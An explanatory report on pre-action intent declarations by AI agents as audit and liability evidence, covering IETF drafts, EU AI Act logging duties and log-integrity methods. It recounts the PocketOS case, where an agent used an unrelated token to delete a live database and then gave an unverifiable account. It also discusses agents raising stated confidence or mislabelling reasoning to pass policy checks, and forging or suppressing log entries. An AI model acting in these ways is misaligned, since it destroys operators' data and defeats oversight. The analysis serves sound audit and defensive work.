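# Declared-intent records from AI agents as evidence for audit and liability

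## What a declared-intent record is

A declared-intent record is an entry that an AI agent files before it does something consequential, such as paying a bill or deleting a database. The entry contains the agent's goal, its reason for the act, its own rating of the risk, and the name of anyone who approved it. Engineers and standards writers propose such records because agents now handle money, customer data and live computer systems with little supervision, and ordinary logs show what they did but not why. They hope an auditor, a regulator or a court could look up the reason instead of guessing at it.

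How much such a record can prove depends a good deal on who supplied each part and when.

### Agents, tool calls and recorders

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns text, an agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out through a software tool, takes in the result and picks the next one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes the usual parts of an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and planning software. The guidance advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but in practice agents already go beyond this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that delete files, send messages and issue payments.

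An AI model acts by producing a tool call, which is a request to run a command, send a message, move money or take some other action. The software around the model, called a harness, executes the request. A tool call consists of a tool's name and some arguments. *EPISTEME* (2026), a design for coding agents, gives the example of a shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer and normally needs only one argument, the command. *EPISTEME* makes two more arguments compulsory. Before any command can run, the model has to label the kind of act under "type" and explain its purpose under "reason".

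A log is a file to which software adds an entry each time something happens. The recorder is the software outside the agent that receives the agent's declarations, signs them (attaches a cryptographic code that exposes later changes) and writes the log. In *EPISTEME*, the harness writes the log. It compares the agent's working files before and after a command and records the difference next to what the model declared. Each entry therefore contains the effects the harness measured and the model's own declaration, which may be false even though it is in the log.

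The *EPISTEME* harness makes the model give its reason before a command runs, but appends the log entry afterward. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, would require the recorder to sign and store the declaration before the act can go ahead. A declared-intent record in the full sense needs this stricter order. If the clock and the log are sound, a reader can then rule out that someone wrote the reason afterward to fit the outcome.

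Current law requires less. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)", which covers what happened but doesn't mention reasons. In the United States the question is still open. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By November the institute's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) had released a summary of the replies, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments.

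### An invented payment

The following case is invented. Harrow & Pike, a furniture maker, uses an agent to handle accounts payable: it reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them. One morning an email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier, Lindqvist Timber, with details of a "new" bank account. The agent pays Lindqvist's latest invoice, for 48,200 dollars, into that account. The account belongs to a fraudster. Just before the payment, the recorder stored this:

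```
Record       AP-20931
Time         2026-10-06 09:14:22 UTC
Act          pay 48,200 USD to Lindqvist Timber, account ending 7719
Goal         settle invoice LT-3382 before its due date
Reason       invoice matches purchase order; supplier sent new bank details
Risk         low
Approved by  M. Okafor, finance manager
```

The recorder supplied the record number and the time. The agent supplied everything else, including Okafor's name. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, the agent under control often records its own approvals.

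After the loss, the company that sold the agent will point to the human approval in this entry. Okafor may answer that she approved the invoice a week earlier and never saw the change of account. An insurer will want to know where "low" came from. None of them can settle the matter from these seven lines. Suppose Harrow & Pike has a rule that someone must telephone a supplier before paying into a new account. The record has no field for the call. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied with that rule, however many events the log holds.

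A bad payment could plausibly leave an entry that looks legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

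### What the record is easily mistaken for

Four other kinds of text turn up in the same disputes, and people tend to run them together with the declared-intent record.

The action log records that at 09:14:23 a payment of 48,200 dollars went to the account ending 7719 and that the bank accepted it. Even a record of events is difficult to get right. Nian and colleagues describe a log that includes a database query but omits its terms and the data returned, so an auditor knows that something happened but can't reconstruct it. They also find that retries and approvals rarely appear as identifiable steps, so an email that went out without incident looks the same as one that a policy check blocked, the agent reworded and a person approved on the second try. Sato complains that existing logs "record what happened, not why", and a log that fixed all these gaps would still contain no reasons. In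 the invented payment case, an agent that fell for a forged email and an agent under an attacker's control could leave the same log entry.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it together with tool calls and outcomes, and that it include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A trace and a declaration both come before the act, but they differ in form and purpose. The trace may run for pages in no set order, while the declaration is a sentence or two in fixed fields, which the model writes for someone else to read. The two can conflict. For example, Harrow & Pike's agent might write "new account, no confirmation on file" in its trace and "low" in its declaration. An investigator would want both, and would have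 to remember that either may misrepresent what produced the decision.

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorized an agent to do, for instance "pay matched invoices from existing suppliers up to 50,000 dollars". Some drafts use "intent" for this too. *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) specifies a "signed, time-bounded authorization envelope" that sets out, before the agent acts, what a person permits. "Intent" there means the person's intent, while in Sato's document it means the agent's own account of what it is doing. The distinction matters in the invoice case because the payment may well fall within the mandate even if it was a mistake, and the mandate doesn't show why the agent trusted this particular account.

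That leaves the explanation an agent gives afterwards, when somebody asks. It often reads just like a declaration, since it is also in the first person and gives reasons. A real incident shows how weak it can be as evidence.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database. Crane, the founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test area meant to be separate from the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then searched for an access token (a string of characters that works as a digital key) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that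 token for adding and removing web domains, but the agent used it to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command that deleted a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same volume.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups within half an hour of reaching Crane.

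After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the reply became famous as a "confession". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It also wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything and that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands without an explicit request. It added, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it."

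The evidence for these statements varies widely. Railway could confirm the deletion without relying on the agent's account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company, reproduces the command and reports that the token carried the widest access Railway offers. The conversation history would show whether Crane had asked for a deletion, and a log of the session's tool calls would show whether the agent had opened the documentation. The rule the agent quoted can also be checked. Crane found the agent's version consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, although the quoted sentence is about destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and the agent stretched it to cover a cloud volume.

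The statement "I guessed it would affect staging only" describes the agent's state before the command, but the only evidence for it is text the agent produced after the damage, in answer to the owner's question. An agent that had never processed the difference between staging and production would have sent the same command and could have produced the same apology. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Abdelwahab's post repeats the motive as fact, explaining that the agent took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But the command Railway received contained no reason, so the post adds no independent evidence of motive.

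Research beyond this one case also gives grounds for caution. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a language model asked to explain itself produces probable text without access to the causes it purports to describe. The paper compares this to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions sincerely give false reasons for what they did. Healthy people do this too. In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, which the paper cites, subjects who had picked one item over another gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had chosen. This is an argument by analogy, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested whether models could explain a decision by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it. Without further instruction, the models proposed changes that did reverse the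 decision but were too large to be informative. The paper concludes that such explanations are ineffective at best and misleading at worst.

Suppose Cursor had required a declaration, and the recorder had stored this one just before the command: "delete staging volume to clear credential mismatch; staging only; risk low". Crane would then have known that the agent made its mistaken claim about staging before the loss, rather than inventing it afterward to placate him. A declaration that named the production database would have pointed to a very different kind of failure. Either declaration would have given him evidence that he could not get by questioning the agent later. He would still have lost the database, because a declaration can't prevent an action unless other software checks it and blocks the command. Crane demanded barriers of that sort, such as confirmations an agent cannot complete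 by itself and tokens limited to one kind of operation. Railway responded by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

### What someone relying on the record must show

When an agent declares its intent before acting, the record makes it hard to dispute that the agent made the declaration at that moment, but the declaration may still be false. Sato's claim that "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Sato concedes later in the same draft that the record holds the agent's declared intent and "does not verify it".

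So suppose an insurer or a court wants to conclude from record AP-20931 that the agent paid for an honest reason, at low apparent risk and with a manager's consent, and that this affects who bears the loss. That conclusion rests on a chain of claims, and each one can fail while the others hold:

1. The recorder stored the entry before the payment went out.
2. Nobody has altered the entry since (integrity).
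3. The log has an entry for every relevant act, including any earlier attempt that failed (completeness).
4. The payment the agent made is the payment it declared, in amount and destination (correspondence).
5. The stated reason is what actually produced the decision (faithfulness).
6. Payments that the agent rates "low" go wrong about as seldom as that rating implies (calibration).
7. Okafor really approved this payment, to this account, and had the facts she needed when she did.
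8. A court may consider the record at all (admissibility) and finds it persuasive (weight).
9. The record, once the court believes it, changes who is liable for the 48,200 dollars.

Cryptography and careful engineering can do a lot to support claims about timing, integrity and correspondence. They do less for completeness, because a correctly signed log may still lack an entry. They provide only indirect evidence, or none, of the agent's reason and of what Okafor had in mind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which sets out a method for testing claims against logs, states that its verdicts do not establish human intent or legal responsibility. Older precedents for attaching legal consequences to a written declaration include the consent forms patients sign before surgery and the commitments company insiders make in advance to trade shares.

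## What agents are asked to write down before acting

The fullest specification of a declared-intent record is Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards. Version 05 came out on 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December. The text calls the proposal "the IETF standards-track specification" of intent-based authorization, but the header lists standards track only as the intended status. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, the filename changes to begin with "draft-ietf". This one still begins with "draft-sato", so it remains one author's proposal.

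### The fields

In this format, the main part of Harrow & Pike's declaration for the Lindqvist payment might read:

```
requested_action   payment:execute
declared_goal      settle supplier invoice before its due date
reasoning_basis    INFERENCE: invoice matches purchase order;
                   supplier sent new bank details
confidence_level   0.93
hem_urgency        NONE
```

The full entry also has a timestamp, a step number and identifiers for the session, the mandate and the object the agent is working on, which here would be the invoice.

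The requested action is a short name that the software later checks against its rules. No required field holds the amount or the bank account, though a company could put them in an optional field for its own data. If it doesn't, the only hint that the money is going somewhere new is the wording of the reason.

The declared goal is free text of up to 500 characters. The reasoning basis has up to 1,000 characters of free text and a type, which the agent normally picks from six:

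- RULE_BASED: the agent is following a set rule or procedure.
- INFERENCE: the agent worked out from the context that the act is appropriate.
- INSTRUCTION: a person or a higher-ranking agent ordered the act, and the text must identify the source by its mandate or session.
- UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION: the agent wants to find something out before going further.
- MISSION_STAGE: the act moves a larger declared mission to its next stage.
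- RETRY_CONTINUATION: the agent is trying again after a refusal or failure, and must explain what failed, what has changed and why the new attempt should work.

It isn't always obvious which type is right. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is rule-following, while accepting a new bank account because of an email is inference. The Lindqvist payment involved both, but the field takes only one value. A company may write rules that depend on this choice. If Harrow & Pike sent every payment based on inference to a person for review, an agent that labelled this one RULE_BASED would skip the review without having written anything plainly false.

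The confidence level is a number from 0 to 1 for how sure the agent is that the act is appropriate. Numbers below 0.60 count as "uncertain" and those from 0.90 up as "verified". The label "verified" is unfortunate, since Sato acknowledges that the recorder cannot verify the number when it arrives. The number also doesn't measure risk. An agent may report 0.93 both for looking up a delivery date and for deleting a database, though a mistake in the second could do far more harm.

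The last field, hem_urgency, records whether the agent thinks a person should judge the act first ("HEM" stands for human escalation mechanism). The agent enters NONE, RECOMMENDED or REQUIRED. If it enters REQUIRED, the software must hold the act for a person, even if the software's rules would permit it. This safeguard depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong, so an agent that believed the forged email would enter NONE.

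The draft has no field for two of the entries in record AP-20931, the "low" risk rating and Okafor's approval. Her name couldn't go in the goal or the reason either, because the draft bars personal information from both. The nearest thing to an approval is an endorsement made before a session starts. An agent can submit a statement of the outcome it expects, along with the credential of a person or operator who authorizes it, and the recorder signs the statement to endorse it. The draft recommends this step for one class of agent and requires it for another. In the invoice case, such an endorsement might cover "pay this invoice" without showing whether anyone had looked at the account number.

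### One payment from start to finish

The recorder in this design is also a gatekeeper. It logs the declaration and then decides whether the act may go ahead. The Lindqvist payment would pass through it like this:

1. The agent sends its payment request and its declaration in a single call. The recorder rejects any request that arrives without a declaration.
2. The recorder validates the declaration. It checks, among other things, that the fields have the right form, that the identifier is new, that the mandate matches the credential presented and that the step number has gone up.
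3. It writes the whole declaration to the log, adds the time of receipt and its own count of earlier refusals, and signs the entry.
4. It evaluates the company's policy, written in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for access rules.
5. If the policy permits the payment and the agent hasn't asked for a person, the software carries it out and logs the change of state, for instance from "approved" to "paid".
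6. The recorder writes an outcome entry.
7. It compares the name of the act declared with the name of the act carried out, and logs whether they match.

The invented payment could pass all seven steps, leaving Harrow & Pike with a complete, signed set of entries about a payment to a fraudster. Step 2 validates form and credentials, so it wouldn't reveal that the email was forged, and the names in step 7 would match.

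Step 4 uses less of the declaration than the draft's opening implies. Sato complains that existing access rules cannot distinguish two agents that request the same act for different purposes, and presents the declaration as the remedy. But the fields that the recorder must pass to the policy include the reasoning type, confidence and urgency, and leave out the goal and the text of the reason. Unless a company added more fields, the policy still could not distinguish two agents with different goals and the same reasoning type. The free text is mainly for people who read the log later.

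The outcome entry in step 6 is also narrower than its name suggests. Its main field records only what happened at the gate: permitted, denied, waiting for a person, or stalled. If the bank had bounced the payment, that would have to go in a free-text detail field, and an investigator would do better to check an ordinary action log or ask the bank.

After a refusal in step 4, the recorder must tell the agent which fields in its declaration, if changed, would have led to permission. In one of the draft's examples, the agent is told that its next attempt needs a confidence level of 0.75 or above. Suppose Harrow & Pike's policy had that threshold and the agent first declared 0.60. It could try again with 0.80 and get through. The draft requires a retry to explain what has changed, but a vague explanation may draw only a logged warning. Elsewhere, Sato forbids replies that reveal policy thresholds,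 as the 0.75 example does, and also forbids granting extra privileges on stated confidence alone. The log would contain both attempts, which an auditor would need in order to notice the change. If 0.80 followed 0.60 by a few seconds, with no new information in between, the auditor would have good reason to discount the second number.

Version 05 also has a rule that could stop some bad acts. When the recorder has derived the expected outcome from a person's plain-language request, it must notify that person before the agent first changes an outside system that neither the request nor the task's definition mentions. The person can then approve the change, redirect the agent or end the session. In the PocketOS case, if Crane's request had not mentioned the cloud provider, the recorder would have had to notify him before the deletion. This would have worked only if the command went through the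 recorder and the recorder could tell which system the command would change, which a label such as "run shell command" might not show.

### The thin profile

A company can follow the draft and still have a log that contains no reasons, because Sato offers a "thin" profile alongside the full declaration for agents with limited reasoning ability. The thin profile requires the identifiers, the step number, the requested action, the urgency and a timestamp, but makes the goal, the reasoning basis and the confidence level optional. For the Lindqvist payment, the agent would have to supply little more than "payment:execute" and "NONE".

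The draft cautions that thin entries give less accountability and recommends full declarations for high-value or high-risk acts. It words this recommendation as a "SHOULD", which in IETF documents allows exceptions for good reason, unlike "MUST". The designers of a workflow can refuse thin entries, and the recorder must note which profile each entry used. An auditor who hears that a company "logs intent" under this draft should therefore check which profile its entries used. A thin entry may establish that the agent requested a payment at 09:14, but it gives the auditor no stated reason or confidence level to test.

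### How much the draft claims

The IDP draft states that committed intent is not rebuttable, but its security section includes a passage headed "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof". The two are compatible if the claim is only about when the intent was recorded. The introduction has a version that fits this reading, which is that nobody can fabricate the intent afterwards in a conforming system. That protection is useful against a dishonest operator who wants to substitute a more careful-sounding reason.

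In the introduction, however, Sato goes further and tells developers that without such a record they cannot prove what an agent believed it was doing when it acted, which implies that with one they can. The security section doesn't support this. There, Sato says the record is valuable for accountability, because an agent that acts contrary to its declaration leaves an inconsistency that anyone can find. But this catches only mismatches between declarations and actions. An auditor could use the log to catch an agent that declares a payment and cancels an order, but not one that makes the declared payment and gives a false reason for it, because there is nothing to compare the reason with. The Lindqvist dispute is about why the agent trusted the new account, which is the kind of reason the log can't verify.

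### A format that hashes the reasons

Sharif (2026) takes a different view of what belongs in the log in a second Internet-Draft, *Agent Audit Trail*, published in August. It proposes a common format for recording everything an agent does, including tool calls, replies from tools, decisions, errors and handovers to people or other agents. Like the Intent Declaration Primitive, the draft still has its author's name in the filename. The table compares it with the full profile of the Intent Declaration Primitive.

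| | Sato | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Required text | No field |
| Reason | Required type and text | Optional, stored as a hash |
| Confidence | Required, 0 to 1 | Optional, 0 to 1, for decisions |
| Risk | No field | Optional score, 0 to 1 |
| Rejected alternatives | No field | Optional count |
| Details of the act | Name of the action | Name of the tool and a hash of its parameters |
| Human involvement | The agent's view of whether a person is needed | Optional details of an override; separate entries for escalations |
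| Entry before the act | Always | In certain cases |

They differ most in how they treat the reason. Sharif stores only hashes of the agent's reasoning, its inputs and outputs, and the parameters of its tool calls, to keep personal data out of the log. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and check whether it matches, but nobody can read the text from the hash. A company that wants the originals must keep them in a separate system.

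An investigator would then depend on that separate system for the agent's reasoning. If Harrow & Pike kept the reasoning text, the investigator could use the hash to confirm that it is what the agent produced at the time. If the company deleted it, the hash would show only that some text once existed. Sato keeps the reason readable and tries to protect privacy by banning personal information from it. That suits an auditor better, but it relies on an agent or a filter to recognise personal information in free text every time.

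In an example from Sharif, a payment agent transfers 500 pounds. The decision entry logged just before the transfer contains the type "approve", a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12, a reference to the company's payment policy and a hash of the reasoning. It also records that the agent considered two alternatives but does not identify them, so a reader cannot tell whether one was to telephone the recipient.

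The first version of the Agent Audit Trail did not require any entry before an act. Developers who built software on it pointed out the gap, and Sharif conceded that a log could fully comply with that version yet give no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. The August version requires every entry to state whether it was written before, during or after the act. It requires an advance entry when a decision ends in refusal or escalation, and when a policy or authorization check blocks an agent from delegating work to another agent. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires an advance entry for any payment, handover to another agent or change to an outside system. Lower-risk systems may log ordinary tool calls afterwards.

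A lawyer reading these entries would need to check whether each was written before or after the act. "Success" means that the act worked if the entry was written afterwards, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if it was written beforehand. The Lindqvist payment would show "success" in both senses.

Neither draft has a dedicated "approved by" field. The override field in the Agent Audit Trail records when a person stepped in and changed what the agent was going to do, and an escalation entry names the person or system to whom the agent referred a question. Neither fits Okafor, who approved an invoice a week earlier in the ordinary course of business.

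### Traces and rejected plans

The international guidance from Singapore goes further than either draft. It recommends that the logged trace cover how the agent broke down its goal, as well as rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, and that developers log the agent's inputs and the parameters of its tool calls. It also recommends that companies deploying agents protect these logs against tampering and set up alerts on them, and that users get an interface showing what an agent did on their behalf.

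In the invoice case, the most useful item on that list is the influence of retrieved information, because the agent changed a bank account after retrieving an email that led it to do so. The Intent Declaration Primitive lets an agent point to earlier log entries that bear on its reasoning, but it has no field for an outside document such as an email, so the log would show the connection only if the agent mentioned it. The Agent Audit Trail has an optional hash of the input. Under the Singapore guidance, an investigator should find the email itself in the log, next to the reasoning that followed from it. A rejected plan could matter as much, since an entry such as "Considered telephoning supplier; skipped because invoice is due today" would change how an insurer saw the case.

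Traces are large and risk exposing information, because they contain whatever the agent was reading, including other people's data. The guidance repeats Google's warning that such logs become targets for attack. It doesn't set a fixed format or require anyone to commit the trace before the agent acts, so its timing requirements are weaker than Sato's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Sato and Sharif both present their drafts as ways to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Sato writes that the declaration "is the technical mechanism that satisfies this requirement" for individual acts. Sharif includes a checklist that matches parts of the article to fields in the log.

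Article 12 requires event logs, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, gives the three purposes that determine which events are relevant. The logs must help identify emerging risks and substantial modifications to the system, help the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its name) monitor its performance after sale, and help deployers (the organisations that use the system) oversee its operation. The list does not mention goals, reasons or confidence levels.

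A log can meet Article 12 without containing any declared reasons. A log of flawless declarations could still fall short, because some of the events that matter are not acts the agent would declare. For example, a change to the underlying model may be a substantial modification, and a steady rise in errors may be a sign of risk. Declarations therefore do not satisfy the article by themselves, but they might still help with the Act's purposes. A run of low-confidence declarations, for instance, could alert a deployer to trouble.

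Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to requiring reasons. People significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems may demand from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must give this explanation after the decision, on request, but the article doesn't require the system to record a reason beforehand.

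Sharif's checklist also wrongly treats four items as general requirements: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. VDE explains that these are minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. They make little sense for an agent that pays invoices. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The draft wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

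Six months is short for a legal dispute. If the Lindqvist payment of 6 October 2026 fell under these rules, Harrow & Pike might be free to delete the log in April 2027, perhaps before anyone had sued. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and investigations.

The rules probably would not apply to Harrow & Pike anyway. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which under the Act are mainly those used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and those that act as safety components in regulated products. The list does not include paying a furniture maker's suppliers or the coding work that the PocketOS agent was doing, so most of the agents in disputes like these may have no logging duty under Article 12.

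The duties also do not apply yet. Sharif's draft gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, but when it came out, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, had already postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

### The logging standard

The details of compliance will come mostly from standards, chiefly the international ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. National standards bodies voted on the draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June it had reached the final-draft stage, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for public comment. In November 2026 the German standards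 institute, DIN, still listed its version of the international text as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page.

The European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, matters more for legal purposes. Smith explains that harmonised European standards create a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat a system that follows one as meeting the corresponding part of the Act. An Internet-Draft has no such effect. Sharif claims to support both standards but gets their titles wrong, describing ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency. The first title belongs to ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). prEN 18229-1 is about logging, as the title page of BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) confirms.

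The international draft, as VDE describes it, is also about events. It calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to record includes error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations, timestamps and, where privacy allows, user identities. Agent logs often omit retries and escalations, so following the standard would fill a real gap. A company would not have to record why the agent acted, but the draft doesn't impose a fixed layout, so the company could add a declaration to each entry.

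## Showing that a record is early, unaltered and complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. Anyone relying on record AP-20931 would need different evidence to show that the entry is early, that it is unaltered, and that it is part of a complete log.

### Hash chains

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it, so each hash depends on everything earlier in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that authorizes agents' tool calls from a separate machine, uses this formula:

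```
h(n) = SHA-256( h(n-1), n, entry n )
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, n is the entry's number and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Anyone with the log can recompute the hashes from the beginning and find the first one that doesn't match.

Suppose Harrow & Pike's agent fell for the forged email twice, and the log for that morning has three entries, of which the second is record AP-20931:

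```
1   09:02   pay  3,140 USD to Brandt Fittings,  account ending 2206   h(1)
2   09:14   pay 48,200 USD to Lindqvist Timber, account ending 7719   h(2)
3   09:31   pay  9,750 USD to Lindqvist Timber, account ending 7719   h(3)
```

After the loss, someone at the company changes the reason in entry 2 to "supplier confirmed new bank details by telephone". The new text doesn't produce h(2), so a check fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces h(2) as well, the check fails at entry 3, because the recorder computed h(3) from the old value. Removing entry 2 leaves a gap in the numbering.

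Deleting entry 3 is much safer for the forger, because entries 1 and 2 still match their hashes and neither refers to a later entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that its own log has this problem. The beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks just like a complete but shorter one. A log in which the recorder never wrote entry 3 would also be identical to one from which the forger deleted it, and both would verify.

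Anyone who can write to the log file could also change entry 2 and then recompute h(2) and h(3), because the formula uses no secret.

### Signatures and timestamps

Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a log. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce valid entries. The company that runs the recorder usually has the key or controls the machine that holds it, so it could still rebuild the log.

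Sato's draft describes its log as tamper-evident, but it specifies signatures without a hash chain, so someone could delete entries from the middle. Step numbers must rise but need not be consecutive, so a session with steps 1, 2 and 4 is valid. Deleting only the declaration for step 3 would leave outcome entries with no matching declaration, but deleting every entry for step 3 would leave only a skipped number.

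Chains and signatures also don't prove when the recorder wrote an entry, because the company can set the recorder's clock. Proving the time requires a trusted timestamp. The recorder sends the entry's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for agent audit records, points to a standard format for such timestamps and to services that record hashes in a blockchain instead. Both methods can prove that a text existed by a certain time without revealing it.

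Only a second separates the Lindqvist declaration, at 09:14:22, from the payment. An outside timestamp of 09:15 would show that nobody invented the reason days later to fit the loss, but not that the reason came before the payment. To prove the order, the recorder would have to wait for the timestamp before releasing the payment. Designers may prefer not to wait. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, is designed to add less than a millisecond per event and anchors its records to a blockchain in the background. Its readers would have outside proof of the approximate time, but they would have to trust the recorder that the declaration came before the act.

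Harrow & Pike could easily avoid this problem by putting h(2) in the payment's reference field. The bank would then hold an instruction containing a hash that nobody could have computed before the declaration existed.

A company could timestamp two declarations before every payment, one careful and one careless, and later produce whichever suited it. An early record is therefore much more convincing if there is also evidence that the log is complete.

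### Checkpoints held by someone else

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, which the company gives to an outsider such as its auditor. If Harrow & Pike's auditor received "3 entries" and h(3) at ten that morning, the company could no longer delete entry 3 or rewrite entry 2 without contradicting the checkpoint. *BioFirewall* and *aiAuthZ* acknowledge that nobody can detect a rewrite by someone who controls the whole log unless an outsider holds such a copy.

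Checkpoints can allow lawful deletion. *aiAuthZ* erases old content but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. A court could then confirm that the system made a certain decision but couldn't read any reason recorded in the erased content.

Whoever holds the signing key can still be dishonest in some ways. A company that sends one checkpoint a day can revise that day's entries before sending the checkpoint. It can also sign a false entry, leave an act out, or keep two versions of the log and send checkpoints from one to its auditor and from the other to its insurer.

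A transparency service makes it hard to keep two versions of a record. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues from June 2026, describes a service that works much like a notary. It checks that a signed statement meets its registration rules, adds the statement to an append-only list and returns a receipt that proves the statement is there. Anyone with access can check the list for consistency and see everything a particular signer has registered. According to the standard, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", but it does hold them to what they registered. The list also omits any act that the company never registered.

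### Who could suppress or forge an entry

Sato's draft has three conformance levels, which differ in where the recorder runs and therefore in who can interfere with it.

| Level | Where the recorder runs | What the agent could do to the log | What the company could do to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a library inside the agent's own process | Forge or suppress entries, if it reaches the key | Forge, delete or suppress entries |
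| 2 | In a separate process or container | Little, unless it breaks into the recorder | Forge, delete or suppress entries |
| 3 | In attested hardware | Little, unless it breaks into the recorder | Delete stored entries, but not easily forge new ones |

Attested hardware is a sealed part of a processor. The rest of the machine can't read or alter the code that runs there, and the hardware can issue a signed report of which code it is running. An outsider can use this report to check that the company hasn't swapped the recorder for one that falsifies records.

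Level 1 is weak because the agent and the recorder share a process. Sato's previous version, from 10 June 2026, let the application manage the signing key at this level. An agent that can find a stray access token, as the one at PocketOS did, might also find a signing key. Level 2 puts the key out of the agent's reach, but the company still controls the machine.

The 10 June version also required recorders at levels 2 and 3 to register a record of each session with an outside transparency service. The 30 June version dropped this and kept only a recommendation, listed under level 1. That is a significant loss for anyone who wants to use the log in a dispute. Levels 1 and 2 indicate a good deal about whether the agent could tamper with the log, but in a lawsuit the company may have a stronger motive than the agent to alter it.

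None of the levels guarantees completeness, because the recorder captures only the requests that reach it. Even with a recorder in attested hardware, the PocketOS agent might have deleted the database without leaving an entry, because it sent the command directly to Railway.

### When the recorder itself leaves something out

A hash chain helps little when the software that writes the log is at fault. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

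A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28. It recorded the harness's messages to and from the model and its effects on the computer, such as starting programs and changing files, because a harness can't avoid either. The researchers then compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a rewrite. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

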